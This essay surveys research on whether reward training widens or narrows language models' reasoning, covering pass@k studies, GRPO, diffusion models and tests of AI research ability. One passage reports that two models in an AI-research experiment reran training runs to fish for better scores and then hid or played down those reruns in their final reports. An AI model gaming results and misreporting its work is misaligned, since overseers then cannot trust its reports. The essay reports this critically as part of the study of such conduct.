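No experiment can establish that a model will never solve a problem. A model with a 1.2% chance of success on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about one time in twenty. However, sampling settings can make a solution impossible to generate. Top-p sampling gives the tokens it discards a probability of exactly zero, so it can remove a solution that the model would otherwise find occasionally.

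### Does reward training narrow the range?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on checkable answers. On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits which problems the trained model can solve, and that reward training only makes the base model's existing solutions easier to find. That would fit the earlier finding that even random rewards can raise a Qwen model's accuracy.

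The training algorithm GRPO suggests how a model could lose solutions. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer $i$ gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With eight answers per group, 94% of groups for the 30% problem contain a correct answer, but only 15% do for the 2% problem. In the other 85%, all eight rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from those groups. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the model and may well make the rare solution rarer.

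Two studies fit this account. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's reasoning on its training problems settled into a few rigid patterns. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a method for preserving a model's ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage came from preserving that ability, although the evidence covers only one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks.

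Wu and colleagues made the comparison problem by problem, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each for most models. They counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. These are the numbers of problems that five models gained and lost through reward training:

| Trained model | Gained | Lost | Solved before and after | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 48 | 175 | 2,388 | 793 |
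| Skywork-OR1-7B | 26 | 86 | 2,685 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 28 | 56 | 2,715 | 605 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 8 | 23 | 2,418 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 16 | 23 | 2,474 | 437 |

Some problems would move between these columns without any training, because a model that solves a problem once in several thousand attempts will sometimes miss it. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't plausibly explain the smallest model's 48 gains and 175 losses. It could explain 16 gains and 23 losses, so the net loss is doubtful for at least one of the largest models.

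Even for the smallest model, the losses are small compared with the gain in reliability. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, an earlier version of ProRL was right 96% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the model it started from. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both solved all of them. The losses appeared on other tasks, such as puzzles about counting animals' legs. ProRL solved 28% of these on the first attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but after 1,024 attempts it had solved 30% and the starting model 40%. That matters only to someone who can make 1,024 attempts and recognise the right answer. Systems like FunSearch work this way, so they may miss some solutions by using a heavily trained model.

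Other kinds of training don't seem to have this drawback. Yue and colleagues found that training on solutions from a stronger model widened the range of problems a model could solve, which makes sense because those solutions bring in outside information. Wu's team trained one Qwen model on the same data set in two ways, using either rewards or example solutions. On a set of science and mathematics questions, the reward-trained version did better on first attempts (41% to 36%), but the version trained on example solutions solved more questions within 256 attempts (67% to 55%).

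### Lucky answers

With enough attempts, a model can get the right final answer without solving the problem. The answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that such lucky answers account for the base models' apparent advantage. They counted an attempt as successful only if the answer was right and another language model judged the reasoning correct. On this measure, a reward-trained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

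They also offer a theorem about why rewarding final answers improves reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, and suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and faulty reasoning with a lower probability $\beta$. In a large group, the average advantages are

$$\bar A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar A_{\text{faulty}} = -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

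where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, correct reasoning has an average advantage of about 1.46 and faulty reasoning about −0.36. Training therefore favours correct reasoning, although the reward depends only on the answer.

This explains well why reward training makes a model more reliable, but it doesn't show that training extends the range of solutions the model can generate. If the base model never reasons correctly about a problem, $p$ is zero and training has no correct reasoning to reinforce.

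It is harder to say whether lucky answers explain the crossing. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning on problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model had reached the right answer to 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt used sound reasoning. On AIME, the same was true of five of six problems, after they excluded an ambiguous case. These samples are small, but people checked them, whereas Wen's results depend on a model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning. That model may overrate reasoning in the style of a reward-trained model.

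Luck should matter less on programming problems, since a wrong program rarely passes every test. Yue's team found that base models overtook trained ones on these problems too. But Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on recent programming problems no matter how many attempts it made. Lucky answers probably explain part of the base models' lead on tests like AIME, but much less of their lead on code.

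### Sharper steps and longer solutions

The dispute depends on a distinction between making existing abilities more reliable and adding new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that greater reliability leads to new abilities, because a long solution succeeds only if every step does. Suppose a proof has 30 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 4.5 million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the figure to 95% per step, the model will complete the proof 21% of the time. It can then prove something that was practically out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step.

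On this account, a model should gain the most by practising on problems it can only just solve and then moving to longer ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this ordering can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

There is some direct evidence of new solutions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) took the problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts and retested them throughout training. Some became solvable, but as training continued, the model increasingly failed other problems that it used to solve. A few of the gains may be due to chance. A model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts without any training. Running the base model again would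 show how many of the gains to discount. More convincingly, restricting training to the hardest group of problems raised coverage on difficult tests above the base model's.

Coverage doesn't always fall in ordinary training either. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a small model, OLMo-2-1B, through 13 stages of reward training on GSM8K. Its accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its coverage after 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. The starting coverage of 94.5% does show that for most of the problems, but the increase is, if anything, evidence against a fixed limit.

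They also planted errors in solutions and trained probes to detect them from the model's internal activity. The probes did about equally well at every stage, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.84, so the model's internal representation of mistakes hardly changed. The model became more accurate without any visible improvement in telling good steps from bad ones, which bears on whether it can judge its outputs as well as on what it can produce.

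By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 features, or patterns of internal activity, that had no detectable link with reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. It concludes that training built these features from scratch. The two findings are compatible, because a model could learn new ways to approach a problem without getting better at noticing errors. But "no detectable link", like "never solved", is not conclusive, since a weak link could have been there from the start.

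### New pictures from old parts

Image generators give a clearer view of how a model can produce something that isn't in its data. Suppose a diffusion model's training pictures are $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and it has to remove the noise from a picture $y$, in which the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel. The guess with the lowest average squared error is a weighted average of the training pictures:

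$$\hat x(y) = \sum_i w_i\,x_i, \qquad w_i \propto e^{-\|y-x_i\|^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

If the noisy picture is at a distance of 10 from one training picture and 11 from another, the two get nearly equal weights when $\sigma$ is 10. When $\sigma$ has fallen to 1, the nearer picture gets about 36,000 times the weight of the other. By the end of the process, almost all the weight is on one training picture, so a model that met its criterion perfectly would only return copies of training pictures.

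Real image generators produce new pictures, so they must fall short of this optimum in a useful way. In 2024 Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli proposed an explanation for networks that work on small patches of a picture. Such a network can't compare whole pictures, so in effect it matches each patch to the training data separately. Suppose the training data are a boat under a red sky and a house under a blue one. A network that handles the sky separately from what is below it can also produce a boat under a blue sky and a house under a red one. Two training pictures with 20 independent parts each would give about a million combinations.

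The parts of an output still come from the training data, but they may not belong together. A hand with six fingers can look right in every small patch because each finger has a plausible neighbour. A network that saw only small patches could not detect the mistake, even though it generated every part of the hand. A judge that saw the whole picture could reject it. In this case, the network can generate a wider range of images than it can judge.

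Language models take in the whole text so far, so this explanation doesn't directly apply to them. But many good ideas in research are also new combinations of known parts. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture, for example, took number systems that mathematicians already understood and applied them to an old problem in geometry. A model limited to the parts it learned in training may therefore still have a lot of room to invent.

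### Asking models to invent a method

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether current models can use this room in AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a method for training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The standard was SDPO, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

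On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method. But it made training much slower. After Owen and Bye adjusted for this and excluded changes outside the task, the figure dropped to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. If chance typically moves a useless method's score by a point either way, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Both models recognised this in their written reasoning, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In the final reports, Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its own. The models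 assessed their work more accurately in their reasoning than in their reports, so a poor report doesn't always mean that the model couldn't judge.

Owen and Bye also tested models that knew about SDPO, and these still fell short of the original method. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5 fell short even when it had the text of the paper. Limited knowledge therefore doesn't fully explain the results, because the models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one. However, the test has no human comparison and covers a single method that was good enough to publish. Most researchers asked to match a particular successful paper from scratch would probably fail too.

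Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data meets unfamiliar inputs. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results on a six-point scale. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

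A lack of ideas doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The agents' first hypotheses reportedly resembled the researchers' own early approaches, and one of the papers got 3 out of 4 for originality, its best mark. The agents then abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests on small or artificial data sets. Small tests often reject good ideas. Suppose a new method is right 75% of the time and the old one 70%. If each is tested on a separate set of 50 examples, the new method will score no higher than the old one about a third of the time.

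The agents also had access to an automatic reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts but listed them alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats rather than changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues think this may show a gap between generating and verifying that training could exploit. They note that a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts, since both papers were bad. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

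Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Still, the agents completed all the engineering, which most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had not expected. In these two cases, the models had a wider range of ideas than their results suggest, but they wasted much of it because they chose poorly which ideas to pursue.

### Physics from 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test in February 2026, in a conversation published as IISc's *Fireside Chat*. He suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He thought a system that could pass was still a few years away. By October, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026),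 he was calling it the Einstein Test and expected human-level AI in two to three years.

The data processing inequality doesn't settle whether a model trained on what was known in 1911 could come up with general relativity. The evidence available then didn't imply the theory the way axioms imply a theorem. This limits how confident the model could reasonably be in the theory, but doesn't stop it from writing the equations down as a hypothesis. The model could also check the hypothesis against Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew turned by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. General relativity predicts this extra amount.

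*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models cannot make this kind of discovery. Einstein had too little experimental data to find the theory by generalising from it. He also could not have deduced the theory's axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy concludes that a third process is necessary, a jump to a new explanation, and that language models have no mechanism for it. He suggests that models that can simulate the physical world might provide one.

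The historical point seems right, but the conclusion is too strong. If the data were scarce, Einstein must have chosen between theories partly by other standards, such as simplicity and agreement with special relativity. Physicists wrote about such standards at length, so a model could learn them from text, as it can learn what counts as a careful proof. The test would measure whether it could also use them to find the right theory among so many candidates.

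Researchers have begun to build models that would suit such a test. *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text from before 1905, which predates special relativity. *Introducing talkie* describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its makers tested whether it could write Python, a programming language created decades later. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's correct programs were all single lines or small changes to an example. In one case, it produced a program to decode a cipher by changing one operation in the encoding program. This is a very small invention, but the model can't have memorised it. Results also improved steadily as the models got larger.

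Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. Talkie learned to follow instructions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and its makers acknowledge that this made its behaviour somewhat less true to the period. In a test of whether a model can derive general relativity, a modern judge could unintentionally reward steps towards the right answer. A physicist who picked the most promising of 1,000 theories from the model could also let in modern knowledge, since that choice alone can add about 10 bits.

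The cutoff date also affects what a success would mean. By 1911 Einstein had already published his idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and used it to argue that gravity bends light. A model trained on everything up to that year would start with both ideas. A cutoff of 1905 would leave much more for the model to invent. Failure would be hard to interpret with either date, because the surviving text from the period may be too little to train a model that can do advanced mathematics.
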